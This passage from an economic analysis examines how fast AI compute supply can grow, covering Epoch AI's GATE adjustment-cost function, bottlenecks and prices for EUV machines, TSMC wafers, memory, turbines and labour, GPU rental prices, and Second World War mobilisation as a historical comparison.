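Relative cost = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

By default, the exponent is 4 and the timescale, a, is two years. If additions, x, equal 50% of the stock, a × x is 1, and the average unit costs (2⁴ − 1) ÷ 4, or 3.75, times the slow price. The last unit costs (1 + a × x)³, or 8, times the slow price.

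| Yearly additions as a share of the stock | Average cost per unit | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

Raising additions from 100% to 200% doubles the new compute but multiplies spending by 7.8. Starting from 100%, spending ten times as much buys only 2.2 times as much new compute. At these rates of expansion, the cost function behaves like a supply curve with an elasticity of about 0.5, half of Goolsbee's estimate for ordinary equipment.

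The paper that introduced GATE illustrates the timescale with an example that does not fit the equation. It puts the loss to adjustment costs at around 70% when the exponent is 2, the timescale is one year and yearly investment equals the value of the stock. With those values, the equation reduces to (1 + x)² = 3, where x is the share of investment that becomes compute. That share is about 73%, and the other 27% goes on adjustment costs, so the paper's 70% is probably the share kept rather than the share lost. Epoch AI's documentation for the online version still refers readers to the paper for details of the parameters. The error does not affect the default timescale, which has a separate basis.

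The two-year figure is based on 635 chip-factory projects from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. These projects support two years as a building time, but they provide little evidence of what it costs to build faster. The exponent has weaker support. Epoch AI chose a range of 3 to 5 because it reasoned that the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2. Across the permitted ranges for both parameters, the relative cost of adding 100% of the stock in a year runs from 2.3 to 156.

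Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called the model's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of the formula. Epoch AI says the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones.

### How the function compares with actual growth

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the stock grew smoothly, additions ran at about 110% of the current stock a year, and GATE's defaults give a relative cost of about 12. If additions are measured against the stock at the start of the year instead, they were 200%, and the same defaults give a relative cost of 39. Counting replacements for worn-out chips would raise both cost estimates.

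These multiples are hard to reconcile with how Epoch AI set the price for a slow expansion. It based H on the H100 chip at about $40,000, the price buyers paid during the boom. Multiplying that by 12 gives $480,000 a chip, far too high for Korinek and McKelvey's rental value of about $20,500 a year. If the $40,000 already includes the cost of expanding quickly, an H100 would sell for about $3,300 in a slow expansion, or about $1,000 at a multiple of 39. Some discount is plausible, because sellers can charge more for a chip when it is scarce, but the defaults probably overstate the cost of past growth.

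The function also raises the price of replacing old compute. GATE assumes that 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. An industry that only kept its stock constant would therefore pay 2.3 times the slow price permanently, even though in practice its factories would already be the right size.

Falling costs per unit are consistent with adjustment costs. The multiple depends on the growth rate, so it stays constant for a stock that triples every year, while better chip designs can keep lowering the price. Costs should jump when growth accelerates. Recent data offer few chances to observe this, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of chips sold at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023 and finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024, so the effect of longer lead times is not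 yet clear in the totals.

Past growth may also have been unusually cheap. While AI chips took up a small part of the world's advanced factories, chipmakers could triple AI chip output by switching production lines from other products. Once AI chips use most of those lines, tripling output again means building new ones. The same growth rate could then cost considerably more, and a cost function that depends only on the growth rate does not capture that increase.

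### Why suppliers hold back

A manufacturer may sensibly decline to expand even when prices are high. Factories that make memory chips, advanced processors or power-station turbines have little other use, and demand may have collapsed by the time a new one opens.

Suppose a factory costs $10 billion to build and will be worth $18 billion if the boom lasts but only $3 billion if it ends. If both outcomes are equally likely, the factory is worth $10.5 billion on average, so building it now yields an expected gain of $0.5 billion. But suppose the manufacturer will know in a year whether the boom is going to last, and waiting would mean losing $2 billion in profits if it does. If the manufacturer waits and builds only if the boom is going to last, it gains $6 billion in that case and loses nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is then $3 billion, so waiting is better than building now.

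In this example, building now earns the manufacturer an extra year's profits if the boom lasts but loses it $7 billion if the boom ends. With equal odds, it should build now only if that year's profits would exceed $7 billion. The factory's total value in a lasting boom doesn't affect the decision, because the manufacturer can still collect most of it after waiting. Prices therefore have to rise well above the level that would cover the cost of a new factory before cautious suppliers build one.

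Epoch AI expects AI investors to behave similarly, expanding perhaps tenfold at a time and checking the returns before they continue. It cites the disbelief of investors and chip manufacturers in early 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Longer building times slow each round of checking and force suppliers to predict demand further ahead.

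### What contracts, prepayments and guarantees change

A buyer can make it worthwhile for a manufacturer to build sooner by taking on some of the risk. In the factory example, a promise to pay the manufacturer $5 billion if the boom ends would cut its possible loss from $7 billion to $2 billion, the same as the cost of waiting. Any larger promise would make building now the better choice. With equal odds of the boom ending or continuing, the $5 billion promise would cost the buyer $2.5 billion on average.

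Higher prices could achieve the same result by adding $5 billion to the factory's first-year profits in a lasting boom. But buyers would also pay those prices on everything that existing factories produce. A guarantee can apply to new capacity alone, so it is a cheaper way to get more equipment when supply is tight.

Long-term contracts work this way if the customer has to pay whether or not it still needs the product. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Such a contract gives a cloud company more confidence to buy chips, but it does not protect the chipmaker or the memory supplier unless they have commitments of their own. It also protects the cloud company only if the customer can pay. AI developers would have the least money if demand for AI collapsed, which is when their suppliers would most need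 the payments.

Prepayment removes that problem because the supplier already has the money. It also helps finance the factory, but the customer bears the risk that the supplier will deliver late or go bankrupt. A state guarantee can cover larger losses, since a government can still pay when an industry fails. In Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, the government paid for manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Taxpayers pay for any capacity that turns out to be useless, and a fully protected supplier has little reason to check whether anyone will need its factory.

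Governments can also speed up construction with temporary tax credits. In Fernandes and Rigato's model, firms rush projects already under way to finish before the credit expires, so capacity arrives sooner but costs more to build.

None of these arrangements removes the building time. If a factory takes two and a half years to build, a guarantee signed at the end of 2026 can't increase supply before the middle of 2029.

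## Which inputs are hardest to expand, and what has happened to their prices?

Memory and advanced processors are the hardest inputs to expand at the end of 2026, since both come from factories that take years to build. Buyers have bid up the price of memory several-fold in a year. Gas turbines have waiting lists into the 2030s, but their prices have risen by only 10–20%.

### Processors

Chips make up 60–70% of the cost of an AI data centre and power generation about 7%, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports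 record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, and is looking into a further 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* estimates that this would mean 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The machines are also getting faster, so ASML should add about 45% more capacity in 2027 than in 2026, according to its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML believes it can do all this in its existing buildings.

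The average price of an EUV machine has barely moved. ASML expects EUV revenue to grow by more than 45% in 2026 and shipments by more than 50%, according to a transcript of its October call with investors, *ASML Holding NV*. Dassen said current demand gives ASML more room to raise prices, but the long wait between order and delivery delays the effect. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

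Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's advanced chips. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation with a length in nanometres, using smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2026 the main AI processors are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, which until now has mostly served phones and personal computers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that TSMC would fall short of demand for two years because it had run out of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls for chipmaking machines. They also noted that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022.

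TSMC is building 20 factories, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). The next few will open over the coming two years. According to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a summary of the company's October briefing, a second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. Converting older 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production adds some capacity sooner.

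TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much its prices have risen. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier, and its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 59.5% to 66.4%. These figures imply that production costs rose by about 17%. If the average wafer cost the same to make as before, TSMC made about 17% more wafers and charged about 20% more for each. The actual price rise was probably smaller, because fuller factories and a weaker Taiwan dollar would also have raised the margin.

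Advanced packaging, in which a separate plant joins a finished processor to its memory on a shared base, was one of the main bottlenecks in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's version of the process. But that capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Chip factories could not have matched this almost fivefold growth in two years. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the shortage was easing. Other companies can do some of the packaging for TSMC's customers, and Intel offers a competing method.

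### Memory

Computers keep the data they are working on in a type of memory called DRAM. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips so that data moves faster. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and that the version released in 2026 takes nearly four times as much. So when memory makers switch lines to HBM, they lose roughly three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM they gain.

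DRAM industry revenue, as tracked by the research firm TrendForce, rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026) to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (聯合新聞網, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, 2026). Very little of the increase came from selling more memory. When the surge began at the end of 2025, Samsung's average price rose by about 40% in three months, while its memory shipments grew by only a few percent. Micron shipped about 4% less than in the previous quarter and still earned 12% more.

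If the industry shipped 25% more memory in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the extra memory would have added $10 billion to revenue at the old prices. Revenue actually rose by $151 billion, so the other $141 billion would have come from prices rising to 3.7 times their previous level. If shipments grew by 40% instead, higher prices would still account for almost nine tenths of the increase. With 25% growth, the supply elasticity over the year would be less than 0.2, far below the value of 1 that Goolsbee found for ordinary equipment.

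Newly negotiated prices rose even faster. TrendForce reported that ordinary DRAM prices rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast a further 90–95% rise in the first quarter of 2026. It put the increases in DRAM contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together, these increases would multiply prices roughly sevenfold. Revenue grew less, so many buyers must have paid less than the latest price. Long-term agreements that cap prices now cover nearly half of purchases, and TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by only 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026.

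The official US producer price index for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26%, much less than memory prices, because it averages memory with many parts that are not scarce.

AI companies can get some of the memory that would have gone into phones and personal computers, but not enough to end the shortage. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 3% of the world's DRAM, and that even a 50% fall would free only 14%. Phone production is already shrinking as memory gets more expensive, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026), and the supply of memory for personal computers may shrink in 2027 as memory makers move more capacity to servers.

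High prices for ordinary memory can also limit the supply of HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM cost more than four times as much as ordinary server memory, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), so makers had good reason to favour it. But TrendForce expected ordinary memory to become more profitable than HBM from early 2026. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would probably have to pay more for HBM if they wanted memory makers to switch more production lines to it.

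Chip designers can also use less memory. Nvidia is reportedly considering eight layers of HBM instead of twelve in its Rubin Ultra processor. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more processors. The shorter stacks would cost 10–20% more per unit of memory, because each stack's bottom layer costs the same however many layers sit on top. Lasting relief depends on new factories. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026, and its customers plan several very large plants that will open in stages over the coming years.

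### Power and grid connections

Data centres need electricity as soon as their chips arrive, and gas turbines are one of the quickest ways to add a large supply. GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, is already selling delivery slots for 2030 and 2031 and some for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). It plans to make 30 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2030, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. New contracts cost 10–20% more than comparable ones at the end of 2025.

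Turbine prices have risen surprisingly little for a product with a waiting list of four years or more. The 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that the largest AI companies would gain from paying much more. In its forecast, turbine makers would earn about $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of equipment over five years. If buyers offered $200 billion, the extra money would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capital spending at its 2025 level and raise the cost of a data centre by only about 7%. Renting a gigawatt of compute costs $10–13 billion a year, according to Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. A one-month delay to a gigawatt of compute therefore costs about as much as the turbines to power it.

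Manufacturers remember expanding in the early 2000s to meet a surge in demand that then collapsed. They may value orders that last into the 2030s more than the highest price today. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no need to invest more to meet current demand, although he did not rule out expanding beyond 30 gigawatts a year. He expects about 80% of the machines for the current expansion to be in place by the end of 2027.

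Electricity from the grid also has to pass through transformers, which change its voltage. GE Vernova's prices for new orders of grid equipment will rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. In February the company finished buying the transformer maker Prolec, and it expects investments in Prolec's factories to raise output substantially in 2028.

Connecting equipment to the grid can take longer than making it. The 2025 essay reported that a large new power source took more than five years to connect to the American grid. Some data centres avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Others could use the grid's spare capacity outside peak hours. A Duke University study cited in the essay found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres reduced their use for about 22 hours a year.

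TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has asked cloud companies whether power is holding them back. He told investors, in remarks quoted by Stratechery, that the companies had begun arranging electricity five or six years earlier and now saw TSMC's chips as the bottleneck. Wei has an interest in stressing demand for TSMC's products, but the price rises support his account. Turbines and grid equipment have become slightly more expensive, while the price of memory has risen several-fold.

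### Construction workers and researchers

The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had a workforce of more than 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers, or 5% of the 8 million construction workers in the United States. Dylan Patel estimated that the country would add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026, which implies about 83,000 workers, or 1%. Electricians are harder to find because the country has only about 800,000. If they made up 30% of the workers on these sites, building 20 gigawatts at once would take 3% of the country's electricians, and building 100 gigawatts would take 16%.

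AI companies can afford to attract these workers with higher pay. 100 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $3 trillion, based on the essay's figures. Paying each of the 417,000 workers an extra $100,000 a year for two years would cost $83 billion, less than 3% of that total. Labour shortages are therefore unlikely to stop AI construction for long, but other builders may have to match the higher wages or delay their own projects.

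Higher pay does less to increase the number of researchers, because training them takes years. AI systems that can do some of the research would reduce the shortage of people but increase demand for compute. Similarly, Dwarkesh Patel argues in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast post that if a single H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it could rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the price at the time. He acknowledges that millions of extra engineers might lower the value of each one's work.

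| Input | When new capacity arrives | Growth in output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Orders now run to 2028 and beyond | Over 50% in 2026; 30% planned for 2027 | Roughly flat |
| Advanced chip factories | 2027–2028 for the next ones | 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 | Up by perhaps 20% at most in a year |
| Advanced packaging | Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years | Nearly doubled in 2025 | Unclear; shortage easing |
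| Memory | In stages over the coming years | Slow | About 3.7 times the level of a year earlier |
| Gas turbines | Delivery slots in 2030–2032 | GE Vernova aims for 30 gigawatts a year by 2030 | Up 10–20% in 2026 |
| Transformers and other grid equipment | More output from GE Vernova in 2028 | Unclear | Up by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 |
| Grid connections | More than five years for large US power sources | Up to 76 gigawatts if data centres cut peak use | Mostly paid in delay |
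| Electricians and builders | Quick to hire from other sites, slow to train | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI researchers | Years of training | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why compute has grown threefold a year

If the supply of chips is so tight, it may seem surprising that AI companies' compute has still roughly tripled every year. Dwarkesh Patel splits this growth into three factors:

- Better chips multiply compute by 1.4 a year.
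- New chip factories multiply it by 1.2.
- Factories that switch from phones, computers and other devices to AI chips multiply it by 1.8.

The three factors multiply to about 3 (1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8). The largest, the rise in AI's share of advanced wafers, is the only one with a fixed limit, because that share can't exceed 100%. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That is a 1.43-fold increase, well below 1.8. With the other two factors unchanged, compute would grow 2.4-fold in 2027. If AI took all the remaining wafers in 2028, compute would grow 1.95-fold that year. After that, growth would come only from better chips and new factories, and would fall to about 1.7-fold a year.

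Industry figures broadly support the three factors. Dylan Patel says that every two years Nvidia offers three to four times the performance for 1.5 to 2 times the price. At the midpoints of those ranges, performance per dollar doubles every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. This is close to the same measure but not identical, because a new processor may also contain more silicon.

The factor for new factories is consistent with the growth in lithography machines. About 300 EUV machines were in use in early 2026, and making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors takes roughly 3.5 of them, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on the chip supply chain. Adding 65 machines would increase the total by 22%, and ASML's plans would add another 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028. Capacity should grow slightly faster, perhaps by a factor of 1.25 to 1.3 a year, because new machines are faster and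 old ones are being upgraded.

The second and third factors together give 2.2-fold growth in the number of AI wafers. If power use per wafer stays about the same, AI data centres' electricity capacity should grow at a similar rate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, estimates that this capacity is growing 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold in the past. It forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, close to the growth from new factories alone. The forecast relies partly on Dylan Patel's work, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

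Chipmakers may be able to keep shifting capacity to AI for longer than the 3-nanometre figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. If that share grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach 70% in 2028 and 100% during 2029. But AI's full share is higher, because the 12% leaves out smaller designers and some of the other chips in an AI server. Using older generations would also give up some of the gains from better chips. The same four companies already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, so more processors are of little use unless memory makers convert more of their ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Growth from reallocation will probably slow sharply between 2027 and 2029.

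### Could supply respond faster?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks that high prices will do little to speed up chip supply before 2030, because ASML can't make lithography machines fast enough. He was more optimistic in the 2025 essay he co-wrote, which cautioned against underestimating how much supply responds to price, since chip factories cost little compared with the revenue from their chips. Nvidia was on course for $200 billion of revenue in 2025 from about $6 billion of TSMC's investment, spread over the life of the factories. On those figures, AI companies could easily afford to pay for many more factories.

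Events in 2026 give this argument some support. In notes from March, Kandek expected ASML to make slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. By July, ASML was looking into making 110 in 2028 without a new building. TSMC will spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and its chief financial officer expects the total to keep rising, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC may turn to Samsung or Intel. Demand for phones may also fall further than manufacturers have planned for. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for another 0.7 million Rubin processors, if the processors' makers could also get the memory.

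In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. They became cheaper, as people found new supplies and ways to use less, which is a reason to be wary of predicting shortages. Dwarkesh Patel mentions the bet but thinks compute is different because its supply is less elastic and it has fewer substitutes. He is probably right about the next two years, since TSMC can't use new machines until it has cleanrooms to put them in, but this is much less certain for the 2030s.

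Even a strong supply response would leave compute growth well below its recent threefold annual pace. If new factories raised wafer output by 30% a year instead of 20%, and AI could take no more capacity from other devices, compute would grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Over three years, it would grow 6-fold instead of 4.7-fold, compared with 27-fold at the recent pace. Sustaining that pace without taking capacity from other devices would require wafer output to more than double every year, unless chip designs began to improve much faster.

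### Compute rental prices

Rental prices show how scarce working compute is at a given moment. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200 held firm or grew stronger. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents for these chips to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became common.

Dylan Patel estimated that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run if it lasts five years. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, competition from newer Blackwell chips would push the H100's rent down to about $1 an hour in 2026, and the next generation would push it down to $0.70 in 2027. But he had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year H100 contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. While new chips are scarce, an old chip's rent depends on the value of the work it can do. That value has risen because newer AI models do better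 work and often need less computation.

The data firm Silicon Data found that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. Rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80, according to 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

Data from another firm, Ornn, show larger increases for some chips, but press reports of them differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives rises since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article on the same data, gives 54%, 111% and 143% for the same chips. The Russian figures may instead measure how much higher rents were than they would have been if chips had lost value steadily over six years. Asianet Newsable gives a range of 9% to 143% for that difference, and these are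 also the lowest and highest of all the figures in the Russian article.

The measured price increase also depends on the starting month. According to the Russian article, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. Dwarkesh Patel reported that spot prices, which customers pay for immediate use without a contract, had risen more than 40% since February. A 40% rise from that low would leave prices only about 8% above January's.

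Advertised prices have changed less for older chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) covers 75 providers. Its median price for chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose only from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but part of that increase is probably due to more powerful models joining the group. Together, the sources show that the H100's rent has risen in 2026, when it would normally have fallen, but their estimates of the increase differ.

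Large customers can pay far more than the spot price. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the spot price. AI companies need many chips in one place and strong security for their models, and few providers can offer both at short notice. Other customers still pay lower prices under contracts from earlier years, so the average price lags behind the spot price when it rises.

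One reason for the higher rents is that use of AI is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a given AI model grows about 3.4-fold a year. The amount of text that AI systems process has grown roughly tenfold. Some of that text can be processed by smaller, cheaper models, so the tenfold figure overstates the growth in demand for chips. Epoch AI still thought demand was probably outpacing supply.

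### Cheaper computing from dearer parts

Computing can become cheaper even while the price of every chip rises. Suppose a B200 does the work of three H100s. In January, a company that rented H100s paid about $2 per hour for each one. If it had switched to B200s by August, it paid about $5.65 per hour for three times as much work, or $1.88 for the same amount. Its cost per operation fell by 6%, even though rents had risen by about 50% for the H100 and 13% for the B200. If the B200's rent had not risen, the cost would have fallen by 17%.

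Memory prices can also rise while a computer's total cost per operation falls. Suppose memory makes up 10% of the cost and the other parts 90%. If better designs halve the cost of the other parts per operation while the price of memory triples, the total falls from 100 to 75, of which memory accounts for 30. If the cost of the other parts then halves again and the price of memory doubles, the total rises to 82.5 despite the better designs.

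### How much of the extra spending went on higher prices?

Until late 2025, most of the extra money bought more equipment. In 2025, US compute grew faster than spending on it, packaging capacity nearly doubled, and memory prices did not surge until the last months of the year.

Since then, higher prices have taken a much larger share. Klein found that the capital spending of six large technology companies tripled between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, roughly doubling each year. In the latest year, the annual rate rose from roughly $500 billion to $1 trillion. Over the same period, higher DRAM prices added about $141 billion to memory makers' quarterly revenue, or $560 billion at an annual rate.

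The six companies paid only part of that, because phone makers and many other businesses also buy memory. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that consumer devices use about 28% of the world's DRAM, so most of it goes to servers and other business equipment. If the six companies bought 30–50% of the total, either directly or inside servers, higher memory prices cost them an extra $170–280 billion a year, or between a third and just over half of the increase in their spending.

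At the old memory prices, their spending would have risen by about 45–65% instead of 100%. Newer chips provide around 1.4 times as much computing per dollar. Combining the two gives a 2.0- to 2.3-fold increase in the compute they bought in a year, slightly below the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for chips sold since 2024.

This estimate is rough because it depends on the six companies' share of memory purchases. It also leaves out price rises for storage, TSMC's wafers and power equipment, which would lower the growth in quantity further. But some of the companies' spending has not had time to produce compute. Dylan Patel noted that Google's 2026 budget includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction of data centres that will open in 2027.

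Suppliers' higher costs for materials, energy and labour could explain part of the price increase, but probably little of the rise in memory prices. Memory makers sold only slightly more, and Chiam and colleagues found that their profit margins on ordinary DRAM had surged. Most of the $170–280 billion was therefore economic rent for the memory makers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron received 87% of the industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. ASML's gross margin also rose over the year, from 51.6% to 57.5%, although Tom's Hardware attributes its record profit largely to demand for upgrades.

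## How much output have countries moved to one purpose before, and how fast?

The largest and fastest shifts of output on record took place in the Second World War. The United States spent 2% of its output on the military in 1940 and 42% in 1943. Peacetime investment booms have been far smaller. Investment in American railways was a little over 2% of output a year in the late nineteenth century, and mining investment in Australia, an extreme case for a rich country, reached about 8% around 2012. The war is evidence of how much output an economy can shift when its government controls production and many of its workers start out unemployed. AI companies have to bid for what they need, so the peacetime booms are a better guide to their costs.

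### Military spending in the Second World War

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the share of national income that six great powers spent on the war. The Soviet figures use constant pre-war prices, and the others use the prices of each year.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
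| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | – |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |
| Italy | 8% | 12% | 23% | 22% | 21% | – |

Harrison thinks the military share of Germany's output probably reached three quarters in 1944, shortly before the country's economy collapsed. The Soviet Union changed fastest, raising its military share by 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942. The largest two-year increase was 38 points in Britain and 31 in the United States. Japan's share rose by 43 points, but only between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing the war.

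These shifts were mostly real changes in what factories made. At constant prices, the American share for 1943 was 43%, almost the same as at current prices, so weapons did not become more expensive relative to other goods. Harrison infers the same for Britain. In the Soviet Union, weapons became cheaper while food prices rose. This is surprising if buying much more of something normally raises its price.

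Part of the explanation is that governments controlled prices, so shortages led to queues and rationing rather than higher prices. Supply also improved quickly. American factories built 24,900 combat aircraft in 1942 and 74,100 in 1944, using standard designs, interchangeable parts and workers with little training. Factories begun before the United States entered the war were opening just as orders rose.

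Multiplying Harrison's shares by his GDP estimates shows roughly how much non-military output fell. American output grew by 48% between 1940 and 1943, which covered almost four fifths of the increase in military spending, and non-military output fell by about 14%. In Britain, non-military output fell by about a third between 1939 and 1943, or somewhat less if imports supplied part of the military's needs. In the Soviet Union, which was losing territory as it mobilised, total output fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, and non-military output fell by roughly 70%.

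### What made such shares possible

The United States entered the war with a large reserve of labour. According to figures published by the Independent Institute, an American research group, the unemployed, the armed forces and everyone working for the military or its suppliers together made up 17.6% of the labour force in the 1940 fiscal year. Nearly all of them were unemployed. Their combined share was more than 40% from 1943 to 1945, when nearly all of them were in war work. The people idle in 1940 could therefore have filled roughly two fifths of the war jobs. Harrison notes that the United States also had much more unused industrial capacity than the other powers before the war.

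Countries without that reserve had to take more from civilians. Britain had studied its problems in the First World War and planned controls in advance, according to Harrison's (2019) lecture *World War II*. Food made up 60% of working-class spending, so officials saw controlling food prices and rents as the key to holding down inflation. They had most of a rationing system ready when the war began. The government introduced conscription in May 1939, with a list of protected occupations so that the army would not take workers industry needed.

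Governments also stopped some civilian production. The United States ended the manufacture of private cars in February 1942, which released factories, steel and trained workers all at once. It also meant that families could not compete with the army for new cars by offering to pay more.

Rich countries found it easier to move output to war. Britain was small and depended on imported food and fuel, but it moved more than half of its output to the war without a major breakdown in food or power supplies. Harrison credits its transport, commerce and administration. Italy, which was much poorer, never moved more than 23%. Germany extracted 30–40% of the national product of occupied France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the farming regions of eastern Europe. The Soviet Union was the main exception, and it relied on coercion, control of the harvest and Allied aid.

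Historians disagree about how much central planning contributed. At first, American officials gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to complete the highest-rated contracts first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings lost their meaning. Officials could avoid blame for delays by giving every contract the top rating, A-1, so A-1 soon became little more than permission to look for materials. The government split A-1 into ten grades in November 1941 and later added ratings above it, up to AAA.

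Its eventual replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency asked for what it needed, the War Production Board divided up the expected supply, and the agencies passed their allotments down to contractors. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain the success of American war production, though many histories credit it. It became compulsory only in July 1943, when the United States was already starting to cut back munitions production. They think output lagged at first because factories took time to build, and that markets did much of the coordination, as in the California gold rush of 1849.

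The dates support them on this plan, but don't show that the same shift could have happened without the government, which bought the weapons, drafted the soldiers, controlled prices and closed competing industries.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Even with these powers, the American government tried to buy far more than the economy could produce. The dispute that followed is an early example of economists using national accounts to work out how much output could go to one purpose.

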